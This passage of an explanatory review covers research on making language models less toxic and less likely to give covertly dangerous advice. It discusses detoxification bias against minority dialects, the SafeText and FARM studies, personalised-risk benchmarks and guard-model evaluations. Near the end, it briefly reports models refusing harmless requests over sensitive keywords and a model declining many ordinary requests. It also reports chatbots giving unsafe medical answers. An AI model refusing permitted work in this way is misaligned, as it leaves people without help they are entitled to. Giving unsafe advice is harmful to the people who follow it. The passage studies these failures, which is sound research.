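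Part of the explanation is that a scorer's flags become less reliable as toxic text becomes rarer. Suppose a scorer flags 80 per cent of toxic texts and 1 per cent of harmless ones. If 10 per cent of a model's texts are toxic, about nine in ten flagged texts are toxic. If mitigation reduces the toxic share to 0.5 per cent, fewer than three in ten are, although the scorer's error rates are unchanged. Lowering the toxicity score further then mostly removes harmless text.

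### What detoxification removed

The false alarms affected some groups more than others. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7 per cent of the original model's continuations and in 4.1 per cent of those with a toxicity score above 0.5. After the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2 per cent of the continuations above that score. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged continuations and judged about a third to be toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear.

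Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the filtered models predicted human-written text, using the loss (the logarithm of perplexity). The strictest training filter raised the overall loss to roughly that of an unfiltered model a third of the size. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, filtering raised the loss most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best.

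Filtering also affected dialects unequally. Perspective API gave toxicity scores above 0.5 to 28 per cent of sampled tweets in African-American English, compared with 15 per cent of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. A filter based on these scores therefore removes a larger share of African-American English, which was already rare in the training data. The model's loss also rose more on African-American English after filtering.

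Welbl and colleagues then used the tweets as prompts. After the strictest training filter, the probability of toxicity was still 22 per cent for prompts in African-American English and 14 per cent for the other prompts. Human raters found hardly any toxicity in either group and no clear difference between them. The scorer may therefore have caused most of the remaining gap, although each group had only 100 texts.

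Standard quality checks would have missed much of this. Ratings of grammar and comprehensibility barely changed. Loss can miss it too, as Welbl and colleagues prove for output filters. Suppose a filter accepts every text x with a probability of at least ε and tries again after a rejection. Then the new probability of x is at least ε × p(x), so for a text of n tokens

increase in loss per token ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/ε)

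If the filter accepts texts about women only once in a hundred million attempts, the system will almost never write about women. Yet the loss on a 100-token text will rise only slightly, by at most 0.18 per token. A small gap in loss therefore does not rule out bias, although a large gap is evidence of it.

### Why harmless words became suspect

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same kind of damage in GPT-2 with four detoxification methods: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, GeDi, and an output filter that kept the least toxic of ten continuations. GeDi contrasts the next-token probabilities of wanted and unwanted text.

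"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" (2021) tested the models on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and on equivalents in African-American English, which largely separates the effect of dialect from that of subject matter. A third set contained harmless tweets that mention minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM increased perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on the tweets that mention minority identities.

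Stronger control widened the gap. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at high strength. Because perplexity is exponential and can exaggerate how bad the output looks, Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare the detoxified models' continuations with plain GPT-2's. All four methods reduced toxicity, but quality was consistently lower after prompts in African-American English than after prompts in White-aligned English. The largest drop was in staying on topic, where crowdworkers preferred GeDi only half as often after African-American English prompts.

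The labelled comments are the cause. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of these groups appear unusually often in toxic examples. Annotators who don't know African-American English also tend to label harmless sentences in it as toxic. A classifier trained on such data can score well by treating a group's name or a feature of the dialect as evidence of toxicity. Such a pattern is called a spurious correlation because it helps predict the label but has nothing to do with whether a text is abusive.

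The decoding formula can turn a mild bias of this kind into a near-ban. Suppose that 8 per cent of all comments in the training data are toxic, but 30 per cent of those containing "gay" are. A classifier that looks only at this word gives the text a 0.70 chance of being harmless, compared with 0.92 for an average comment. Bayes' rule then multiplies the word's probability by 0.70 / 0.92, or about 0.76, relative to a neutral word. This penalty is modest, but GeDi raises the classifier's score to a power, by default 30 according to Xu and colleagues, which shrinks the multiplier to 0.76^30, or about 0.0003.

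Toxic and non-toxic comments differ systematically in whom they mention and who wrote them, unlike GeDi's positive and negative film reviews. Xu and colleagues found the bias with every method they tried and concluded that training on biased labels causes it, regardless of the control technique.

### Whether better data and scorers solve the problem

Researchers had far more resources for toxicity than for most other hazards, and their methods did make text less toxic. But the automatic score kept improving after it no longer matched human judgments of toxicity well, and part of the improvement came from suppressing harmless text. For hazards with less data and weaker classifiers, these problems would probably appear sooner.

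It would also be harder to notice, because checking a warning about two medicines may take a pharmacist, while an ordinary reader can see that an advertisement for bassoon lessons is harmless. Toxicity scores do not measure such dangers. Welbl and colleagues list incorrect medical information among the harms that toxicity does not cover.

Better datasets and classifiers seem able to reduce these faults when the biases are known. Xu and colleagues suggest clearer instructions for annotators and training methods that tolerate biased data, though they note that the existing training methods were far from perfect. Welbl and colleagues also think that less biased classifiers could reduce the trade-off. For example, if the training data contained enough harmless comments with the word "gay", a classifier would be less likely to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. But someone has to know which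 words and dialects to check, and that is harder for a hazard that spans many subjects.

Recent detoxification methods lower the score much further, but they provide little evidence on this point. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) presents TIDE, which optimises the Perspective score directly. A language model converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. TIDE keeps the prompt's wording but makes small random changes to these numbers, generates a continuation for each altered version and scores the continuations with Perspective API. It uses the differences between the scores to estimate which changes to the embeddings would lower the score, makes those changes and repeats the process until the score falls below 0.5.

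Saglam and Kalogerias tested it on 1,199 especially difficult prompts from Gehman and colleagues' benchmark. They also reran several older methods, including RAD (2023), which adjusts token probabilities with a trained reward model, and SASA (2025), which adjusts them according to how the model's internal representations separate toxic from non-toxic text. The table shows results for a large version of GPT-2, with three continuations per prompt.

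| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| SASA, strongest setting shown | 0.579 | 62.1% | 4.20 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2% | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 25.0% | 7.46 |
| RAD, at similar perplexity to TIDE | 0.209 | 12.0% | 5.50 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.53 |

SASA did poorly partly because the model in this test almost always picked its most likely token. With more random sampling and 25 continuations per prompt, SASA reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 99 to 44 per cent, and TIDE reduced it to zero.

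TIDE's low failure rate is less impressive because the evaluation uses the same classifier as the method. A continuation counts as toxic if Perspective API scores it above 0.5, and TIDE keeps adjusting until that score is below 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge this advantage and rescored the texts with Detoxify, an independent open-source classifier. On GPT-2, TIDE's lead over RAD in average maximum toxicity shrank from 0.053 to 0.007. On Qwen3-4B, a newer model, the lead remained large, with TIDE at 0.091 and RAD at 0.237. Perspective API alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though the two classifiers could share a bias.

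They used prompts from BOLD, the dataset in which Welbl and colleagues had found the uneven losses, but measured only the toxicity and fluency (as perplexity) of the continuations. These measures cannot show whether quality still drops for harmless text about minorities or in their dialects. A system that changes the subject whenever a prompt mentions a minority could score well on both.

Newer training data alone has not solved the problem either. Llama 3.1-8B, without safety training or added control, produced a toxic continuation for 62 per cent of the difficult prompts, nearly the same share as GPT-2. Qwen3-4B did so for 30 per cent.

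Comparing future methods with these results will also be difficult. Perspective API has changed, so Saglam and Kalogerias had to rescore all the older methods. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, with no direct support for moving to a replacement. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a lesson about the measurement infrastructure that research depends on. Researchers will need another scorer and will have to check it against human judgement, including on the dialects and identity words that Perspective API handled badly.

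## 2022: covertly unsafe text and the claim that existing methods do not transfer easily

By 2022, researchers could lower a language model's toxicity score, though the model then did somewhat worse on harmless text about minorities. They had no comparable score for advice that injures people without sounding violent. Mei and colleagues defined this kind of text and suggested how developers could keep language models from producing it. Their paper offers definitions, examples and proposals but no experiments.

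### Overt, covert and indirect danger

Mei and colleagues classify text by whether following it would injure someone and whether the violence is explicit in the words. Overtly unsafe text, such as "punch his face", meets both criteria. Covertly unsafe text, such as advice to pour water on a grease fire, meets only the first. Indirectly unsafe text gives no dangerous instruction but may still contribute to an injury. Their example is "she has no life", which might push a person with a mental illness towards self-harm.

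They describe overt, covert and indirect danger as zero, one, and two or more degrees of separation from physical harm. Insults and hate speech fall into the indirect group. The detoxification methods of 2020 and 2021 therefore dealt mostly with text that is further from physical injury than the grease-fire advice, but much easier to recognise.

The definition applies only to a statement's literal meaning. "Consume potatoes to cure cancer" counts as safe because eating potatoes is harmless. The text would be unsafe if it also said that no other treatment is necessary. This probably makes labelling more consistent, but it leaves out harm from what a reader infers. Someone who believes that potatoes cure cancer may stop chemotherapy without being told to. In later studies of medical advice, a missing warning counts as a fault.

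### Limited, incompatible and incorrect information

Mei and colleagues divide covertly unsafe text further by what is wrong with the system's information. One category is limited information, where the system lacks a relevant fact. It might recommend drinking lemonade from a copper vessel, for example, without the information that the two react to form something toxic. The missing fact can also be about the reader. Almond milk is a good substitute for cow's milk, but not for someone with a tree-nut allergy. Mei and colleagues call such advice conditionally unsafe.

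Incompatible information consists of recommendations that are each acceptable alone but dangerous together. Bleach and rubbing alcohol may each remove a stain, but mixing them produces toxic chloroform. Running for an hour and taking the asthma drug salmeterol each raise the heart rate, so combining them can raise it dangerously. A system cannot avoid this problem by never recommending two things at once, because some situations require two. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, the right advice is to call the emergency services and to give epinephrine if it is available.

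One example of incorrect information is the advice to hold down a person having a seizure, which makes injury more likely.

These groups overlap, as Mei and colleagues acknowledge. For example, not knowing that bleach and alcohol react is also a case of limited information. The division is still useful because the remedies differ. A system that lacks a fact needs to be given that fact, while a system that has learned a popular falsehood needs a reliable source to override it.

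### A claim in one sentence

Mei and colleagues note that earlier research had concentrated on sentiment, topic, persona and keywords. They then claim, in a single sentence, that adapting control methods to covertly unsafe text is "not trivial" because such text spans many domains. They give no further argument for the claim and do not test it. "Not trivial" is also a weak claim, since it would be true even if a solution took only a few months of work.

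The paper's conclusion goes a little further, describing covertly unsafe text as having "no overtly unifying common thread". This suggests a missing step in the argument: dangerous advice on different subjects, unlike praise or complaint, has no shared vocabulary for a score to rely on.

Mei and colleagues nevertheless expect that researchers can adapt the existing methods, and discuss several. One is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of safe and unsafe advice, or on people's judgements of its answers. Others had already done this for toxicity. But developers cannot find the examples by keyword search, so Mei and colleagues suggest looking through advice forums and having crowd workers and domain experts label the results together.

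Prompting requires far fewer resources. A developer could put an instruction such as "respond to the query with a safe response" before each question. This can work only if the model can already distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones.

They also suggest PPLM, which shifts a model's activations using an attribute classifier, with "safe" and "unsafe" in place of "positive" and "negative". The logical constraints and lookahead of the NeuroLogic methods might keep unsafe text out of the output. A program could also compare the generated text with a knowledge base of safety facts. In their example, a sore throat remedy should recommend water at 100°F, which is warm, but the model writes 100°C, which is boiling. A check against the stored remedy would catch the change.

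All of these proposals require someone to supply the relevant facts, whether in training examples, a classifier, a set of clauses or a knowledge base, while prompting depends on the model already containing them.

### The grease fire under weighted decoding

Weighted decoding, which multiplies each next-token probability by a score for the desired attribute, shows the effect of a missing fact. Suppose a model must continue "To put out a grease fire, throw on some" with "water", "baking soda" or "flour". Baking soda can smother a small grease fire. Water is dangerous, and so is flour, because flour can catch fire. The example uses invented probabilities and scores and treats "baking soda" as one token.

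None of the three contains anything rude, so a toxicity classifier gives each a 0.99 chance of being non-toxic. Multiplying all the probabilities by the same number and rescaling them leaves them unchanged. Raising the scores to a high power, as GeDi does, makes no difference because the three scores are still equal.

A classifier with knowledge of kitchen safety might give water a score of 0.02, baking soda 0.95 and flour 0.05. A classifier that has learned about water but not flour might give flour 0.95 as well.

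| Next token | Model's probability | With the toxicity score | With full kitchen knowledge | Without the fact about flour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| baking soda | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| flour | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The method works well when the classifier has full kitchen knowledge, so weighted decoding is not restricted to sentiment or topic. With partial knowledge, flour becomes more than twice as likely as it was without control, because the program takes probability away from the danger the classifier recognises and shares it among everything else, including the danger it misses.

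### Why a score for each item is not enough

Some simple scores cannot represent covert danger, however much data people collect. Mei and colleagues do not argue this, but it follows from their examples of incompatible and conditionally unsafe advice.

Consider a score that gives every item in a text a fixed number of danger points, adds them up and flags the text if the total exceeds a threshold t. The fixed bonus for topic words that Yang and Klein used as a baseline has the same form. Now take four combinations of a person and a food. Honey is dangerous for a nine-month-old baby, because it can cause botulism, and egg is dangerous for an adult with an egg allergy. Well-cooked egg is fine for the baby, who has no allergy, and honey is fine for the adult. The points would have to satisfy

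baby + honey > t

allergic adult + egg > t

baby + egg ≤ t

allergic adult + honey ≤ t

Adding the two inequalities for the unsafe combinations shows that the four items' points must total more than 2t. Adding the two for the safe combinations shows that the same points must total at most 2t. These cannot both be true, so no choice of points and threshold works. The same contradiction arises for any four items A, B, C and D if AB and CD are unsafe while AC and BD are safe.

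Logical clauses of the kind that NeuroLogic uses can express these combinations. The formula

(not baby or not honey) and (not allergic adult or not egg)

rules out both dangers and allows both safe meals. But someone has to write a clause for every dangerous pair. Among 1,000 items there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Most of them are harmless, but someone has to check them to find the others. There are also about 166 million combinations of three items. And, as with the grease fire, the clauses would block warnings as well as dangerous advice.

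The proof does not apply to a discriminator that reads the whole text, because such a discriminator does not have to add up separate scores. It can assign a high risk to honey for a baby without assigning any to honey or babies on their own. The discriminators in FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts all take the preceding text into account, so in principle they could do this, though they would still need to have learned that honey is dangerous for babies. The proof rules out word lists as a general solution, but not control methods with a more capable discriminator.

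### SafeText: measuring the problem

Collecting even a small set of examples took a lot of work. Levy, Allaway and colleagues (2022), in *SAFETEXT*, began with about 17,000 posts from two Reddit forums for deliberately bad advice. Five crowd workers judged each post, and the researchers kept the 2,147 that at least four of the five thought could lead to physical harm. Workers then judged whether a child would have the common sense not to follow the advice, and the researchers kept the 370 posts for which at least three out of five answered no. This step removed openly violent posts, such as one about swallowing a live grenade.

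The researchers split each post into a scenario and a piece of advice, and workers wrote safe advice for the same scenario. In one scenario, a grease fire, the unsafe advice is to throw water on it. The dataset has 367 scenarios and 1,465 pieces of advice, 370 of them unsafe. The researchers kept only about 2 per cent of the original posts, but the pairing provides the safe and unsafe examples on the same subject that a safety classifier needs.

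Levy and colleagues had three models continue every scenario three times, which gave 1,101 texts per model. Crowd workers judged that 1.5 per cent of GPT-2's texts and 0.5 per cent of GPT-3's could lead to physical harm, compared with 7 per cent for COMET-GPT2, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on a large collection of commonsense facts. One of GPT-3's texts was advice to use both ammonia and bleach if you could not decide between them.

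The rates for GPT-2 and GPT-3 are low partly because many of their continuations contained no advice, such as one telling people prone to headaches that they were not alone. COMET-GPT2's extra training on commonsense facts did not make it safer. The training made it describe actions more often, which gave it more opportunities to describe dangerous ones. Levy and colleagues also suspect that the training brought out false claims the model had learned earlier.

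GPT-2 usually assigned a higher probability to the unsafe advice. Its perplexity was lower for the safe advice in only 44 per cent of scenarios. Levy and colleagues think the exact wording may explain part of this. In weighted decoding, the safety score would have to outweigh any such bias towards unsafe text.

They then tested whether GPT-3 could recognise the danger by giving it a scenario with a piece of advice and a yes-or-no question about possible harm. It correctly classified 75.9 per cent of the unsafe advice and 88.8 per cent of the safe advice. For example, it wrongly classified advice to spray the lubricant WD-40 on squeaking brake discs as safe.

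This was a good result for a model with no training for the task, and better than the researchers had expected. But GPT-3 would still make a poor filter. If 0.5 per cent of a model's texts were unsafe and GPT-3's error rates stayed the same on those texts, it would miss about a quarter of the unsafe texts, and only about one in thirty of the texts it flagged would be unsafe.

Levy and colleagues also tried three language-inference models, which judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models scored the unsafe advice as more likely than the safe advice to follow from the scenario in 40 to 84 of 367 cases, depending on the model. The researchers found no pattern by domain in these errors, such as more of them in medicine or science. This is consistent with the claim that covert danger spans many domains, but only weak evidence for it. Advice can be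 dangerous without contradicting the scenario, so the models may make these errors for reasons unrelated to safety.

Levy and colleagues did not test whether existing control methods transfer to covertly unsafe text. They measured how often models produced or overlooked dangerous advice, but they did not apply PPLM, GeDi or any other control method to their scenarios, so their results do not show how much these methods would have helped.

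### Looking up the missing fact

Some of the same researchers then tried to supply the missing knowledge from outside the model. *Foveate, Attribute, and Rationalize* (Mei, Levy and Wang, 2022) describes FARM, a system that judges a piece of advice in three steps. First, GPT-3 names the information required. For the question whether to store leftover lemonade in a copper vessel, this would be the "interaction between lemonade and a copper vessel". A program then searches Wikipedia or Google for that phrase. Finally, GPT-3 receives the question and up to five extracts from the search results, and writes a verdict with a source and an explanation.

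Searching for a short phrase has an advantage over searching for the full question, which may contain details that lead to irrelevant results. One version of FARM kept only Google results from .org, .edu and .gov addresses, on the assumption that these are more reliable. The table shows the percentage of the advice in SafeText that each system classified correctly.

| System | Safe advice | Unsafe advice | Overall |
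|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 alone (Levy and colleagues) | 88.8 | 75.9 | 85.5 |
| FARM, Google, three extracts | 90.4 | 90.5 | 90.4 |
| FARM, Wikipedia, three extracts | 90.4 | 93.2 | 91.1 |
| FARM, restricted Google, one extract | 90.0 | 95.4 | 91.4 |
| FARM, restricted Google, five extracts | 87.7 | 95.9 | 89.8 |

FARM missed between 4 and 10 per cent of the unsafe advice, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-3 alone. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the search, because FARM also used a newer version of GPT-3 than Levy and colleagues had and received up to 16 worked examples, while their test gave none. With five extracts, FARM identified slightly more unsafe advice but rejected more safe advice. Mei, Levy and Wang suspect that the model is more likely to reject advice when any of the retrieved text mentions a possible harm.

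The search also made explanations easier to check. Without it, GPT-3 correctly warned against putting vinegar in the eyes but cited a web page that did not exist. But FARM depends on the quality of the sources it finds. It assigned a higher probability to its explanations than GPT-3 did without search, even when its verdict was wrong, so a convincing but mistaken source could make it more confident in an error.

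FARM can handle lemonade, cleaning products and medicine with a single procedure instead of a separate classifier for each, which counts against a strong reading of the 2022 claim. However, it evaluates finished advice and does not control generation. Using it for weighted decoding would require a search for every candidate token. With 200 candidates per step, as in FUDGE, a 50-token answer would require 10,000 searches. Checking the finished answer and replacing it if necessary would be much more practical.

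### Everyday danger in newer models

GPT-3's result on SafeText is now mainly of historical interest. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested much stronger models on 319 short scenarios based on injury reports from American hospitals. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model chooses the most likely injury from four options and judges its severity. It then judges how a possible action, such as telling the grandmother, would affect the risk.

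GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average, but did less well on questions about actions. The best score was 74 per cent on an action's effect and 66 per cent on how severe the injury would be afterwards. The questions about actions matter more for unsafe advice, because a model may answer correctly that a grease fire can burn someone and still be wrong about whether water will make it worse. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Jindal and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, which do not show what advice the models would give unprompted.

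In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues put 222 ordinary health questions, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever, to four public chatbots in late 2024. Physicians rated the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They judged 5 per cent of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet unsafe, and 13 per cent of those from GPT-4o and from Meta's Llama.

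These rates are far higher than GPT-3's 0.5 per cent on SafeText, but this does not mean the newer models were more dangerous. GPT-3 often continued the text without recommending anything, while the chatbots answered requests for advice. The chatbots' raters also had medical training and applied a professional standard. Only one physician rated the answers to each question, so the exact figures are uncertain.

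Draelos and colleagues separately recorded answers that left out a critical fact or failed to ask a necessary question. For example, a baby under three months old with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care, so general advice about fever can be dangerous if it does not mention age. The literal definition that Mei and colleagues chose fits such answers poorly, because every sentence may be true and the danger lies in what the answer omits.

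Omissions are dangerous outside medicine too. *HelpBench* (2026) looks at advice on privacy, safety and security, including advice for people with an abusive partner. It reports that most models answered a question about removing spyware with technical instructions and did not mention that sudden removal can provoke physical violence. The instructions may be technically correct, but recognising the danger requires knowing how abusers react when they lose access to their victim's phone, which is very different from knowing kitchen chemistry.

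Models can also make the opposite mistake and refuse harmless requests, much as toxicity classifiers raise false alarms. In tests with pictures of everyday situations, *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) found that some models refused harmless tasks because of a sensitive keyword, while models still had considerable difficulty identifying unsafe behaviour. A model that reacts to alarming words can therefore refuse a harmless request and still miss a danger that involves no such words.

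### When the danger depends on the reader

No classifier can judge from the text alone the danger of almond milk to someone with a nut allergy, or of aspirin to someone with a bleeding disorder. Mei and colleagues also discuss an explanation that recommends the shingles vaccine because it builds immunity to a painful disease. They consider it covertly unsafe because it does not say that the vaccine is only for adults.

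Giving a model information about the reader is not enough by itself. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combined 157 user profiles with requests that are harmless for most people but risky for that user, such as an order for beer from someone who is pregnant. Eighteen models, given the profile with each request, refused an average of only 18.6 per cent of the risky requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, 63.8 per cent, but it fulfilled only 69.5 per cent of the same kinds of request when they came from a user without the risk. Three versions of Llama Guard, a model built to label text as safe or unsafe, refused between 4.4 and 5.8 per cent of the risky requests.

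Refusal is a crude measure of safety, because a model that answered a question about fasting with a suitable warning for someone with an eating disorder could still fail the test. Some profiles also describe criminal records, so a model is supposed to refuse to help a person convicted of arson light a fire. That refusal rests on a judgement about the user's intentions, whereas almond milk is dangerous to someone allergic to it whatever they intend. Even so, the low scores suggest that the models of 2024 often failed to connect a request with facts they had been given about the user.

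Real conversations give more direct evidence of how much the reader matters. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected complete chat histories from 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the safety of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7. Roughly one in five conversations counted as high-risk, meaning that their worst answer scored 3 or less.

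For 5,657 of the conversations, the user's earlier chats had revealed something relevant, such as a chronic illness. The researchers rated these conversations again with that information, using a rubric from *Safe for Whom?* (2025) for judging how safe advice is for a specific user. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk now counted as high-risk. The increase was largest for fitness advice, where the share of high-risk conversations rose by 26 to 30 percentage points. Heavy lifting, for example, is harmless for most people but not for someone who recently had an operation.

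The judge may have exaggerated this effect, since it may look harder for dangers when it sees a list of a person's illnesses. But between 6 and 10 per cent of the high-risk conversations moved the other way. One of the researchers read 128 of the conversations rated high-risk without the profile and found a concrete fault in each, but no clinicians checked the ratings.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that the share of high-risk conversations rose with each main version of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. The share fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2, which served far fewer of the conversations. The rise does not establish that newer models give worse advice, since the researchers suggest that these models may sustain longer conversations. A longer conversation has more chances to count as high-risk because its worst answer determines the rating. Still, the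 trend is not evidence that covertly unsafe advice disappears as models improve.

One remedy is to check each answer against the user's details before sending it. *PA-CoT* (2026) does this for nutrition advice. A model receives the patient's data and a finished answer, and checks the answer for a short list of clear dangers, such as honey for a baby under one or an allergen for someone at risk of anaphylaxis. This narrow definition of danger is meant to avoid false alarms. A separate step adds warnings that suit the patient.

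Another remedy is to train a model to make the comparison. In *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) created 5,001 fictional prescriptions, each with a 20-field patient profile that included age, allergies, kidney function and current medicines. Ibuprofen, for instance, is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin. They trained the models to go through 17 kinds of risk, give a reason for each decision and then reach a verdict. They tested the models only on drugs absent from the training data.

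| Model | Unsafe prescriptions flagged, before training | Safe prescriptions flagged, before training | Unsafe prescriptions flagged, after training | Safe prescriptions flagged, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.5% | 0.0% | 87.1% | 3.7% |
| Llama Guard | 0.3% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 6.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.4% | 80.3% | 96.3% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.2% | 15.0% | 96.6% | 13.4% |

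WildGuard and both versions of Llama Guard are detectors of harmful content. Before training, they either passed almost every prescription or rejected most of them, and removing the patient's profile barely changed their results. Qwen3-14B, a general model, did much better without training. In a further round of training, it wrote down the facts about the drug and compared them with the patient's details before listing any risks. This reduced its false alarms from 13.4 to 7.2 per cent and left its detection rate almost unchanged.

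Models that went through the same training without the profiles were 12 to 20 percentage points less accurate. This is expected if the danger lies in the combination of drug and patient, since a model given only the drug has to guess.

The fictional patients were probably easier than real ones. A language model wrote the prescriptions, and medical students checked only about a tenth of them. When Khosravi and colleagues applied their models to records of real patients, the models found most of the relevant hazards, but only 27 to 41 per cent of the risk categories they flagged were correct. The researchers judged correctness using their own rules, which were imprecise.

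The success with new drugs is still relevant to the idea that covertly unsafe texts have no common feature. The models could not have memorised from this training which patients should avoid those drugs, so they must have combined what they already knew about the drugs with a learned habit of checking the patient's details. The same procedure can therefore recognise different cases of dangerous advice, even if they share no vocabulary. Khosravi and colleagues tested this only within medicine, on common prescription drugs, and not whether a model trained on prescriptions would also notice the danger of lemonade in a copper vessel.

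## 2022 to 2026: whether detectors and safety training carry over to new kinds of harm

Khosravi and colleagues' models could assess drugs that were absent from their training data, but the kind of harm stayed the same. A general assistant has to avoid many kinds of harm, and since 2022 developers have mostly dealt with this by listing them and collecting examples of each. They use the examples to train both assistants and separate guard models, which label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. This answers Mei and colleagues' objection only if the trained models also work on harms that are missing from the list or rare in the examples.

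### Lists of hazards

MLCommons, an industry consortium, divides harm into 12 hazard categories for its AILuminate benchmark. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) lists them as violent crime, non-violent crime, sexual crime, child sexual abuse, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, weapons, hate, self-harm and sexual content.

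Other lists of harms use different categories. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports results for 14 of the categories in WildGuardMix, a dataset for training and testing guard models. These include copyright, cyberattacks, social stereotypes and two kinds of misinformation, but not bad advice. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses 11 categories from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, including political campaigning and unqualified professional advice, but not copyright.

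The table shows which categories four texts would probably fall into, judging by the categories' names and short descriptions. Annotators with the full guidelines might classify them differently.

| Text | AILuminate | WildGuardMix | OpenAI and Meta policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ibuprofen is fine with your warfarin" | Specialised advice | Misinformation causing material harm | Unqualified professional advice |
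| "Pour water on a grease fire" | No clear match | Misinformation causing material harm | Physical harm |
| The full text of a new novel | Intellectual property | Copyright violations | No clear match |
| A false date for an election | None of the 12 | Disinformation | Political campaigning |

AILuminate's specialised advice category covers only medical, legal and financial advice, so it excludes advice about kitchen fires. da Cruz Filho and colleagues noticed this kind of gap and widened the category to include other harmful advice.

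The choice of list of harm categories also determines what counts as a new kind of harm. If researchers remove "specialised advice" from their training data, they remove the sentence about warfarin. If they instead use WildGuardMix's categories and remove "violence and physical harm", the sentence may well be classed as misinformation and stay in the data.

A category on the list can still be hard to detect. da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta that reads a list of hazards and names the ones a text violates, on 1,176 AILuminate prompts. They merged the 12 hazards into seven categories and scored each one by F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged texts that belong in the category, with recall R, the share of the category's texts that the model flags:

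F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

On a scale from 0 to 100, the larger version of Llama Guard 3 scored 78 on physical harm and 73 on sexual content, but only 42 on harmful advice. Harmful advice was among the three weakest categories for all five models compared, which ranged from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Because this held regardless of size, the researchers suspect that the category's definition is at fault. The test had only 76 prompts about harmful advice, so the exact scores are uncertain. The models classified only prompts, so the test did not cover dangerous answers to innocent questions.

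### Guard models on unfamiliar policies

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 existing guard models on a much longer list of risks. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight areas, such as finance, law, education and social media, and extracted over 1,000 rules in more than 400 risk categories. Language models with weak safety training then wrote texts that broke each rule. The researchers paired each text with a harmless rewrite on the same topic, so half of the examples are safe and a guard model cannot succeed by recognising the topic alone.

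The table gives F1 scores for six of the guard models. GDPR is the European Union's data protection law.

| Guard model | Online communities | GDPR | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 70.5 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 74.3 | 66.4 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 60.9 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
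| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 63.3 | 32.7 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 28.6 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.9 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| Azure Content Safety | 16.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

Half of the texts were unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 50 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 67. Many of the models' F1 scores are lower. The models usually erred by missing unsafe texts. On social media, the 19 models had an average precision of 70 per cent and an average recall of 48 per cent.

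A detector with a low F1 can also be more useful than one with a higher F1. The smaller version of Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion parameters, averaged 48.5, ahead of the larger version's 42.3. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that larger guard models are not always better. But the smaller model flagged about half of the unsafe texts in every domain, and its scores imply a precision of about 50 per cent, so it did about as well as tossing a coin. The larger model missed most violations in several domains, but in cybersecurity it found 70 per cent of them with few false alarms.

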